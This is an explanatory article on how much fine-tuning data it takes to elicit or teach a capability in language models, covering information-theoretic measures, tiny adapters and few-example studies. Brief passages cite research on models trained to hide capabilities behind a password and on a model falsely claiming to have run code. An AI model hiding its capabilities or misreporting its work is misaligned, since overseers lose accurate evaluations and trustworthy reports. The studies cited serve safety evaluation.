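# How Much Task Data It Takes to Unlock a Capability an AI Model Lacks

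## What it means for a model to lack a capability, and how data is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a model fails at a task, further training on examples of the task will often make it succeed, but the amount of data needed varies by many orders of magnitude. A handful of examples is sometimes enough, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports models that still showed substantial resistance to such training after about 300 million tokens of specialist biology text.

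Much of that spread depends on whether the model already had the capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls training *elicitation* when it brings out a *latent* capability, which the model has but does not ordinarily show, and *teaching* when it has to add the capability. According to *Bits That Count*, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. Before training, a model with a latent capability and a model without the capability can get identical test scores.

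### How training gives a model its abilities

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers (usually billions) that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training changes these numbers, and *pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true continuation a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

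This stage produces a *base model*, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Given a quiz question, it may write another one instead of answering, because quiz questions often come in lists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior".

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of *demonstrations*, each pairing a prompt with a good response. Models commonly learn traits such as following instructions this way, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers usually score only its predictions of the response tokens.

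*Reinforcement learning* can work without written demonstrations. The model produces its own attempts at a problem, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a second model fitted to human preferences or, in the version with verifiable rewards summarised in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), a set of rules that compares the output with a reference answer. Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*), and skills that are nearly absent are also difficult for some common algorithms, which judge each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and gets 16 tries, all 16 will fail about 98% of the time. Every score then equals the group average, so the update has no higher-scoring attempts to make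 more likely.

Any of these later stages can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. *Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) are a common way to reduce the memory needed. They freeze the original weight matrix W and learn a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For example, a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, under 1 per cent of the original. Training fewer parameters does not, by itself, reduce the number of examples that a task requires.

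### Six ways to score zero

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its average score, taken over many questions of one kind and many phrasings of the prompt, stays significantly above a baseline and changes little under small rewordings. By this definition, one wrong answer is weak evidence that the capability is missing. A single item can fail because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a script that misreads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats such a failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

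Failure by every model on every question is more informative, but it still doesn't show the cause. Suppose six models take a test of 50 short-answer questions about the mechanism of a lock called the Orrin 7, and each scores 0 out of 50.

| Reason | What happened | Where the knowledge is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant | The pretraining corpus included the service manual, but the model responds to each question with another question | In the weights; nothing has yet drawn it out |
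| Refused | Developers trained the model to decline questions about defeating locks | In the weights, behind the refusal |
| Deliberately hidden | Someone trained the model to answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a password | In the weights, open to anyone with the password |
| Unlearned | The manufacturer complained, and developers trained the model further to remove what it had learned from the manual | Uncertain: perhaps gone, perhaps only suppressed |
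| Filtered out of pretraining | Developers deleted documents about the lock from the corpus before training began | Absent, apart from whatever the filter missed |
| Never available | The lock came on the market after the developers had assembled the corpus | Absent |

A grading script that marks answers only as right or wrong would miss refusals that a person reading the transcripts would spot at once. The hidden, unlearned and ignorant models might all give the same kind of fluent wrong answer.

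A model with a dormant capability can score zero on a test of it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters gave the correct antonym of a word 0 per cent of the time with no examples in the prompt, 31 per cent with one example and 90 per cent with eight. The model's weights were the same in all three cases. Eight word pairs are too few to teach a vocabulary, so the examples must mostly have shown the model what kind of answer was expected.

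Researchers sometimes build models that deliberately hide capabilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities unless given a password, to find out which elicitation techniques work on them.

The two kinds of real ignorance differ mainly in who can supply the missing data. Text that a developer filtered out still exists, and other people may have it. There may be no training data yet for a lock released last month. The categories also overlap in practice, since filters miss some documents and a developer can add refusal training to a filtered model.

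### Units of a data budget

A *data budget* is the amount of data a fine-tuning run uses. Researchers can measure it by counting *unique examples*, which are the distinct items in the training set, or by counting the tokens in those items. They can also count *steps* or *epochs*. A step is one update of the model's weights, made after each *batch* of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Another measure is the budget's share of pretraining, which is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

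Suppose a training set holds 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and the run goes through it three times in batches of 16.

- Unique tokens: 1,000 × 500 = 500,000.
- Processed tokens: 3 × 500,000 = 1.5 million.
- Steps: 3 × 1,000 ÷ 16 = 187.5, or about 188.
- Share of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens: 1.5 million ÷ 15 trillion, or one ten-millionth.

If 400 of the 500 tokens in each example are prompt and the loss is computed only on the response, the model is trained to predict only 300,000 of those 1.5 million tokens.

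The same conversion works for the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance*. Each used 80,000 unique examples, two passes and batches of 16, which makes 10,000 steps. That came to 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in pretraining. An "example" may be only part of a document. The source corpus has 24,453 documents, and the higher count of examples presumably comes from cutting long papers into pieces that fit the model's 2,048-token window.

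Steps are the most misleading of these units because a step can be any size. In O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run, one step covered about 4.2 million tokens, nearly three times as much text as the entire invented run above. They also tabulated the largest fine-tuning attacks in earlier studies of safeguards, and the ranking depends on whether attacks are measured in steps or examples. Łucki and colleagues (2024) ran up to 3,000 steps but used at most 1,000 unique examples. Tamirisa and colleagues ran at most 500 steps, a sixth as many, but used up to 54,258 examples, about 54 times as many, in batches of up to 128.

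Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the competing measures in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and note that existing toolkits for this kind of evaluation have not fully dealt with the problem. Reinforcement learning makes data even harder to count, because the dataset may be a few thousand short problems while the model writes most of the tokens that the run processes.

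### What has to be fixed before "how much data" has an answer

Even when data is counted in the same units, estimates of how much is needed can differ greatly for the same model and skill. These estimates depend most on the recovery threshold, the data quality, the training method, and how closely the test items resemble the training items.

The *recovery threshold* is the score or loss at which a study counts the capability as regained. Researchers often express it as a share of a gap:

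share recovered = (score after training − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before)

If a model scored 60 per cent before unlearning and 20 per cent after, recovering half the gap means reaching 40 per cent, and recovering 95 per cent of it means reaching 58 per cent. The last part of the gap can be much harder to close. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95 per cent took thousands to tens of thousands. These figures count parameters, not examples, but a higher recovery target can only increase the number of examples needed too.

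The bottom of the scale also needs a definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold just above zero, below which a correct answer is effectively impossible for the model, and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably. Lucky guesses and half-formed skills fall in between. On multiple-choice tests, a model can score well above chance without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a widely used four-option test of biology knowledge related to weapons, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. A model that used only this rule and knew no biology would therefore pass a threshold of 45 per cent.

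Data quality matters because some examples are more informative than others. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several defensible answers, among them "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one demonstration may be enough to show which kind the task requires. That works when the model can already produce all three. When it has to learn many separate facts, the data has to include every one. A careful author can cover 100 facts in 100 examples, but drawing examples at random, with every fact equally likely, takes about 519 on average to cover them all. Nobody has a general rule for converting quality into quantity, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question how much data, and of what quality, a dangerous capability requires.

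Changing the training method can reverse a result even when the data stays the same. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples of three kinds of misbehaviour and varied the share of adapter parameters that training could change. One of the three, claiming to have run code that it had not run, was something the model already did on rare prompts. When training could change 5 per cent of the parameters, the model reached 64 per cent of the level that full adapter training produced for that behaviour, and 0 per cent for the other two. When training could change all of them, the difference disappeared. These were behaviours, not skills, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they show that an example count means little unless the training method is also reported. Learning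 rate and other settings also matter.

A model trained on the test questions can memorise the answers, so its score does not show whether it had the knowledge before training. If the training material is too far from the test, the score can understate what the model learned. For example, if the material covers a type of question that makes up a tenth of the test, and what the model learns does not carry over to other types, even perfect learning can add only ten percentage points to the total score.

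A model may also improve on a test just by getting used to its format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 general multiple-choice documents, screened to exclude the biology being tested. Both models gained about two points on the biology test, and the gap of nearly ten points between them remained. This is decent evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the subject and wasn't just unused to the format.

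### Who needs the number

An evaluator testing a model before release needs to know what it could do after enhancement by a motivated bad actor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines capability elicitation in roughly those terms and says there is no clear boundary on how much of it to do. The number of examples it takes to bring knowledge back is also a check on claims that it was removed from a model. If it returns after a few dozen examples, none of which contain the answers, it was probably still there. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a worst-case assessment has to include the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

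## Measuring what fine-tuning adds, in bits and parameters

Suppose two models each score 5 per cent on a chemistry quiz, and after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 examples each scores 80 per cent. One may have already known the chemistry and only had to learn the quiz's answer format, while the other may have learned the chemistry from the examples. We can't tell which happened from a plot of accuracy, because the curve rises with more data in both cases.

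Accuracy also discards a lot of information. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent, but a wrong answer stays at 40 per cent, a model that always gives its most probable answer scores the same as before. Researchers have therefore tried measuring how many bits a model absorbs from its training data, how few of its parameters have to change, and the length of the shortest program that gets the model to do the task.

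### Loss as the length of a message

The loss on a label (the answer part of a training example) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A label with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one with probability 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits, and a loss of 0.5 bits means a probability of about 71 per cent. Claude Shannon's work on information theory implies that the loss is also the length of the message needed to send the label to someone who has the same model, using a code that gives shorter messages to more probable labels.

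Donoway and colleagues use this to measure how much a model learns from a dataset. Alice has the inputs and labels of a training set, and Bob has only the inputs. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of how to train it. Alice encodes the first label using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on that example, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining label, using the updated model each time. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without receiving any weights from her.

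The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses on each label *before* the model trained on it. This total is not yet a measure of learning, because some of it may be noise that no model could predict, and the noise adds more bits with every example. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the labels would cost if the finished model encoded the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (sum of first-exposure losses on n examples) − n × (final test loss)

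The final loss is measured on held-out test examples, so a model can't lower it just by memorising its training set. Training can also make several more passes through the data before the final test. Alice sends nothing extra for these passes, but they can lower the test loss, which raises the excess description length.

Here is the calculation for two invented models that each train on eight examples and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits.

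| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-exposure losses | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Sum | 8 bits | 18 bits |
| 8 × final test loss | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Excess description length | 4 bits | 14 bits |

Both models started at a loss of 4 bits and ended at 0.5, but Model B absorbed three and a half times as much information from the labels. Model A looks like elicitation, since two examples were enough to show it what to do. Model B's loss on the labels stayed high for most of the run, as it would if the model were learning the material.

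### What the measure does in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy problems, useful mainly for showing what counts as a bit of learning. In one, labels are chosen at random from four options. Each label takes 2 bits to send both before and after training, because there is no pattern to learn. The excess description length is zero however long the training runs, provided the model doesn't overfit.

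Now suppose a model already contains eight possible rules for a task and assigns them equal probability. It is then trained on a question to which each rule gives a different answer. The correct answer provides 3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 8) and eliminates seven of the rules. If the remaining rule is always correct, later labels add no information, so 3 bits of training data can be enough for perfect performance on any number of questions. In theory, elicitation works this way, with the example selecting an ability the model already has.

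A yes-or-no label can sometimes provide more than one bit, but never on average, so the paper is only partly right to call the one-bit limit a confusion. If seven of the eight rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes", that label provides 3 bits. But this happens one time in eight, and the average over both outcomes is about 0.54 bits. The average is the mutual information between the label and the rule, which cannot exceed the label's entropy, and a yes-or-no label has at most one bit of entropy.

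Teaching looks different when a task consists of many separate facts. Suppose there are 100 facts, each example shows one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves 4 bits whenever it comes up. The paper's formula for this case gives the following amounts:

| Training examples | Total absorbed | Absorbed per example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.9 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 179 | 214 bits | 1.19 bits |
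| 1,000 | 400 bits | 0.40 bits |

The first ten examples seem to add almost nothing, because most test questions will be about the 90 or so facts the model hasn't seen. The amount absorbed per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact, then falls as more of the examples repeat known facts. Donoway and colleagues propose using this rise and fall to identify teaching. In elicitation, the amount absorbed per example should fall from the start.

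Two other toy problems show how the result can be misread. In the first, a rule that saves 3 bits on 1 per cent of test questions lowers the average loss by only 0.03 bits, so a narrow skill can barely affect the result of a broad test. An evaluator worried about one dangerous skill would need a test of that skill alone. In the second, a model learning a new subject may first learn to begin each answer with "The answer is". This format is easy to learn and lowers the loss quickly, so the amount absorbed per example can fall early on, as it does in elicitation, before the model has learned any of the subject. The paper recommends counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

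### Results on real models, and where the measure can mislead

The theoretical paper previews experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. The two patterns appeared across models and tasks, and shuffling the labels brought the excess description length close to zero. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first trained a model on a related skill, such as multiplication written with operators, so they knew it had that skill before the measurement. The earlier training turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and reports that a few bits in a single example could often unlock a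 large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

However, the measure depends on both the model and the training procedure. A learning rate ten times lower makes losses fall more slowly, which raises the first-exposure total even if the model ends up equally good. Model B in the table above could be model A with a badly chosen learning rate. Donoway and colleagues accept this and advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison, but the same learning rate may suit one model much better than another.

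Batch size matters for a similar reason. Under the definition, every label in a batch is counted at the loss the model had before that update. If A and B had each processed all eight examples in a single batch, at 4 bits per label, the result for both would have been 32 − 4 = 28 bits. Batches of 64 therefore make it hard to detect a skill that appears after two examples.

The proof that excess description length is never negative on average assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source, and that no update is expected to make the model worse on that source. Training for too long on too little data breaks the second assumption. Suppose a model's loss is 2 bits on each of eight random labels when it first sees them. It then memorises them and becomes overconfident, and its test loss rises to 2.5 bits per label. The excess description length is (8 ×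 2) − (8 × 2.5) = −4 bits. A clearly negative value is a sign of overfitting or badly chosen settings, while a slightly negative one may be noise from a small test set.

Bob also receives the inputs, so this measure doesn't count what a model learns from the text of the questions or the skill that went into choosing informative ones. The theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, where there may be no written labels to send.

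### Training a handful of parameters

Another approach is to limit how many parameters fine-tuning can change and measure how much of the improvement remains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 parameters gave up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while reaching 95 per cent took thousands or more. The researchers chose the parameters at random, so the result did not depend on finding where in the network a skill is stored. They suggest that each trainable parameter helps to encode which of the model's existing knowledge the task needs.

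A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. In a hypothetical example, a logistic curve over the logarithm of the parameter count that passes through 50 per cent at 100 parameters and 95 per cent at 10,000 would give 19 per cent at 10 parameters, 81 per cent at 1,000 and 99 per cent at 100,000. Beyond the midpoint, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The study found similar scaling across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, and also in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It treats the parameter counts as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

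Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Ordinary low-rank adapters need millions of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, so they built a smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It takes the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts, mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the few numbers that set the proportions of the mixture. Many layers can share the same numbers. Training 13 of them (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a Qwen2.5 model of that size from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Training 120 raised it to 95 per cent.

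The number of parameters needed depends on the training method as well as on what the model already knew, so the 26 bytes do not measure how much mathematics the model lacked. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 per cent, and 120 parameters took it to 84. The authors suggest that the knowledge was already there and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

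The starting score is also somewhat uncertain. In separate experiments with harder mathematics tests, the paper takes its baselines from an earlier study, which put the same Qwen model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning. From that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than four points. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, the model's average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full training.

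None of these runs used a small amount of data. The GSM8K experiment went through about 7,500 problems three times and sampled four answers per problem on each pass, for about 90,000 attempts. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best. A tiny update can therefore come from a large dataset and a lot of compute.

The number of bits stored per parameter also varies, so a parameter count can't be converted directly into bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the storage capacity of adapters by training them on random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory. In a small model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, one on the attention layers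 (which move information between positions in the text) stored 2.03 bits per parameter, and one on the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) stored 3.06.

Tan and colleagues also compared how much of its training data an adapter retained under different training methods. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning and a common form of reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored around 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, compared with 57 for reinforcement learning. The gap was wider when they planted secret two-digit codes in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the codes' bits, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so almost never earned a reward for one. A gain from reinforcement learning is therefore somewhat better evidence of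 elicitation than the same gain from supervised fine-tuning, but it isn't proof, since the model can also retain answers that it happens to produce often.

### The shortest program that does the task

Examples, adapters and prompts can all bring out a skill, and it is hard to compare 50 examples with 10,000 parameters or a page of instructions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all into program length. The hypothesis in the title is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and later training merely surfaces it. Their measure is

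task complexity, given a model = length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target score

The program can use the model's weights and standard Python libraries, which don't count toward its size, but it has to contain everything else. The researchers built three kinds of program. A prompt program contains compressed instructions or examples to put in front of each question. A data program contains compressed training examples, which it decompresses and uses to fine-tune the model before answering any questions. This resembles Alice's transmission to Bob, except that the program must also contain the inputs. An adapter program contains the finished adapter weights.

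They tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion), using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The shortest programs on the best trade-off curve were prompts, the middle ones contained training data, and the longest contained adapters.

| Task | Model | Score without adaptation | Score with the program | Program length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3 32B | Under 30% | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
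| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3 32B | Under 30% | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| English to French (FLORES) | Olmo3 7B | 22.63 BLEU | 34.43 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

BLEU is a score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, all three models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. In the two mathematics rows, the program length depends heavily on the target score. The last six points took a program nearly 300 times as long, and even much longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

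Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from before and after post-training, the stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score on GSM8K. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction following. After post-training, both models had higher best scores, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, barely improved their results.

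The fall from gigabytes to about a kilobyte is therefore the extreme case, and the gigabyte figure is probably a large overestimate. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 48 billion bits, so the longest SmolLM3 program is about the size of a full copy of the fine-tuned model. The largest fine-tuning dataset in the study was only about 30 million bits. In principle, a program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

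Part of the fall may also have a simpler explanation. The paper acknowledges that post-training for both models included training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tasks, so some of the information that had been in the program may have moved into the weights. An evaluator who measures a pretrained checkpoint may greatly overstate the effort needed with the post-trained model that users get.

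Any measurement of task complexity is only an upper bound, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and someone may later find a shorter one. Task complexity also doesn't count the data and computing needed to find the program. A six-digit combination for a safe is only 20 bits long, but a person who doesn't know it may need a million tries. In these experiments, the search used training sets and many runs with different settings, but only the length of the winning program counted. Excess description length also leaves out computing, because further passes over the same examples add nothing to Alice's messages.

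### Whether any of these gives a cut-off

None of the three measures gives a number that separates elicitation from teaching for every model and task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there seems to be no principled way to choose one program length and one score as the boundary of "superficial", so they report the whole trade-off curve. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers its parameter counts only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

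Donoway and colleagues divide the excess description length by the number of trainable parameters and look for the point where adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning. This happened at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and at about 1 bit or more in teaching. A gap that wide would help tell the two apart, but a result of 0.3 bits would fall between the ranges, and Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question. Storage measurements by Tan and colleagues make the lower threshold harder to explain. If adapters can hold 2 bits or more per parameter, they are far from full at 0.1, so something other than capacity must be limiting them. The measurements also suggest that the upper threshold could change with the adapter's position in the network.

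The shape of the curve is probably a better guide than any single value. An evaluator can fine-tune copies of a model on, say, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, counting only the answer tokens, and see whether the bits absorbed per example fall from the start or rise first. Real tasks will often give a mixture of the two patterns, because a model may know some of the facts and lack the rest. The result is easier to interpret if the evaluator runs the same procedure on a *retrained control*, a model trained without the relevant data, to see what the curve looks like when the knowledge is missing.

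## Drawing out skills that pretraining already gave the model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that turns it into a usable assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If this is right, they reasoned, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

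Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, totalling about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 43 per cent of the time. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because both models started from the same LLaMA weights. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, but people still tended to prefer the answers of the model fine-tuned on 1,000.

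None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange. In ten test conversations, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns, while a version trained with 30 added dialogues failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues contain very little about the subjects people discuss, so they must mostly have shown the model how to carry on a conversation.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a smaller model got no better when they increased its training data up to sixteenfold. This is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale, and such a grader may give high marks to a friendly but wrong answer.

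### How a few examples can be enough

A pretrained model can continue a mathematics problem in many ways, because its pretraining data included textbooks, exam papers and forum arguments. Suppose it writes a careful worked solution 5 per cent of the time, and is right 80 per cent of the time when it does and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Its score is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5 per cent. If fine-tuning makes it write worked solutions 95 per cent of the time, the score rises to 76.5 per cent, although the model has learned no new mathematics. Every worked solution in the fine-tuning set, whatever its subject, makes the model more likely to write them, so a few may be enough.

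*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the start of an answer matters, using 120 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. A Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters solved 10.0 per cent of them, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3 per cent. The trained version consistently opened with the word "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to start with that word, it solved 13.2 per cent, so the word alone gave about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning without any extra training.

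Researchers can also draw out a skill by changing a model's internal activations while it works. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, measured the difference in activations between a 4-billion-parameter base model and its post-trained version. They converted the difference to fit a 14-billion-parameter base model and added it as that model answered questions. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, higher than the 67.8 per cent its own post-trained version scored. The researchers did not change the larger model's weights, so it must have had most of the mathematics already.

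### Competition mathematics from 1,000 examples, or one

Chat style is an easy case for the hypothesis. In early 2025, two groups applied the same idea to competition mathematics, for which developers commonly used tens or hundreds of thousands of training examples.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning on each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. After fine-tuning the model on these, they also tried a method they call budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and added "Wait", which often led it to check its work.

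In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They paired each problem with a carefully chosen solution, written either by a person or by a model such as DeepSeek-R1.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those in the AIME.

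| Study | Starting model | Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions | 26.7 → 50.0 (56.7 with "Wait") | 84.0 → 92.6 (93.0 with "Wait") |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 solutions | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 problem, reinforcement learning | 6.7 → 17.1 | 36.0 → 73.6 |

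The first two rows start from the same model, but its AIME scores before training differ by ten points, which is three of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. This may be because Muennighoff and colleagues scored one most-probable answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 samples. Whatever the cause, the two gains aren't directly comparable.

Training on a single problem brought the small model to 73.6 per cent on MATH500, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems. Another problem, which worked about as well, was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it, and the answer supplied for training, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The correct value is about 12.7, which the base model gave in 58 per cent of its attempts. The model seems unlikely to have learned any mathematics from this problem.

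However, describing the training as "one example" is misleading. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 copies of the problem, or 1,024 attempts in total. The best results came after about 1,900 steps, so the model learned from around two million of its own attempts. It was solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising long after that.

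### A fast start and a long tail

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Accuracy kept rising with more examples and roughly followed a power law:

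accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.58. A model with 20 per cent accuracy after 100 examples would reach 32 per cent after 1,000 and 50 per cent after 10,000. Predicted accuracy would pass 100 per cent at a little over 300,000 examples, so the formula can only describe part of the curve.

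They also showed that a preference test can hide this. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples scored 14.7 per cent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while one fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K examples scored 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K-trained model 0.24 per cent of the time.

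GPT-4o also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. This explains how a fast early gain and a long tail can both occur in one training run. Suppose an answer counts only if its format and its reasoning are both right, and the two are independent:

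| Training examples | Format right | Reasoning right | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 100 | 95% | 44% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 52% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 62% | 61% |

In this invented case, 1 per cent of the data gives about 61 per cent of the total gain. Researchers who set the recovery threshold at half the total gain would report that fewer than 100 examples were enough, while those who set it at 90 per cent would report that several thousand were needed.

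The results from s1 are also compatible with a long tail. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024, one problem more than training on the 1,000 chosen examples. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points, so the larger set could still have a substantial benefit. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples reached 72.6 per cent, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that.

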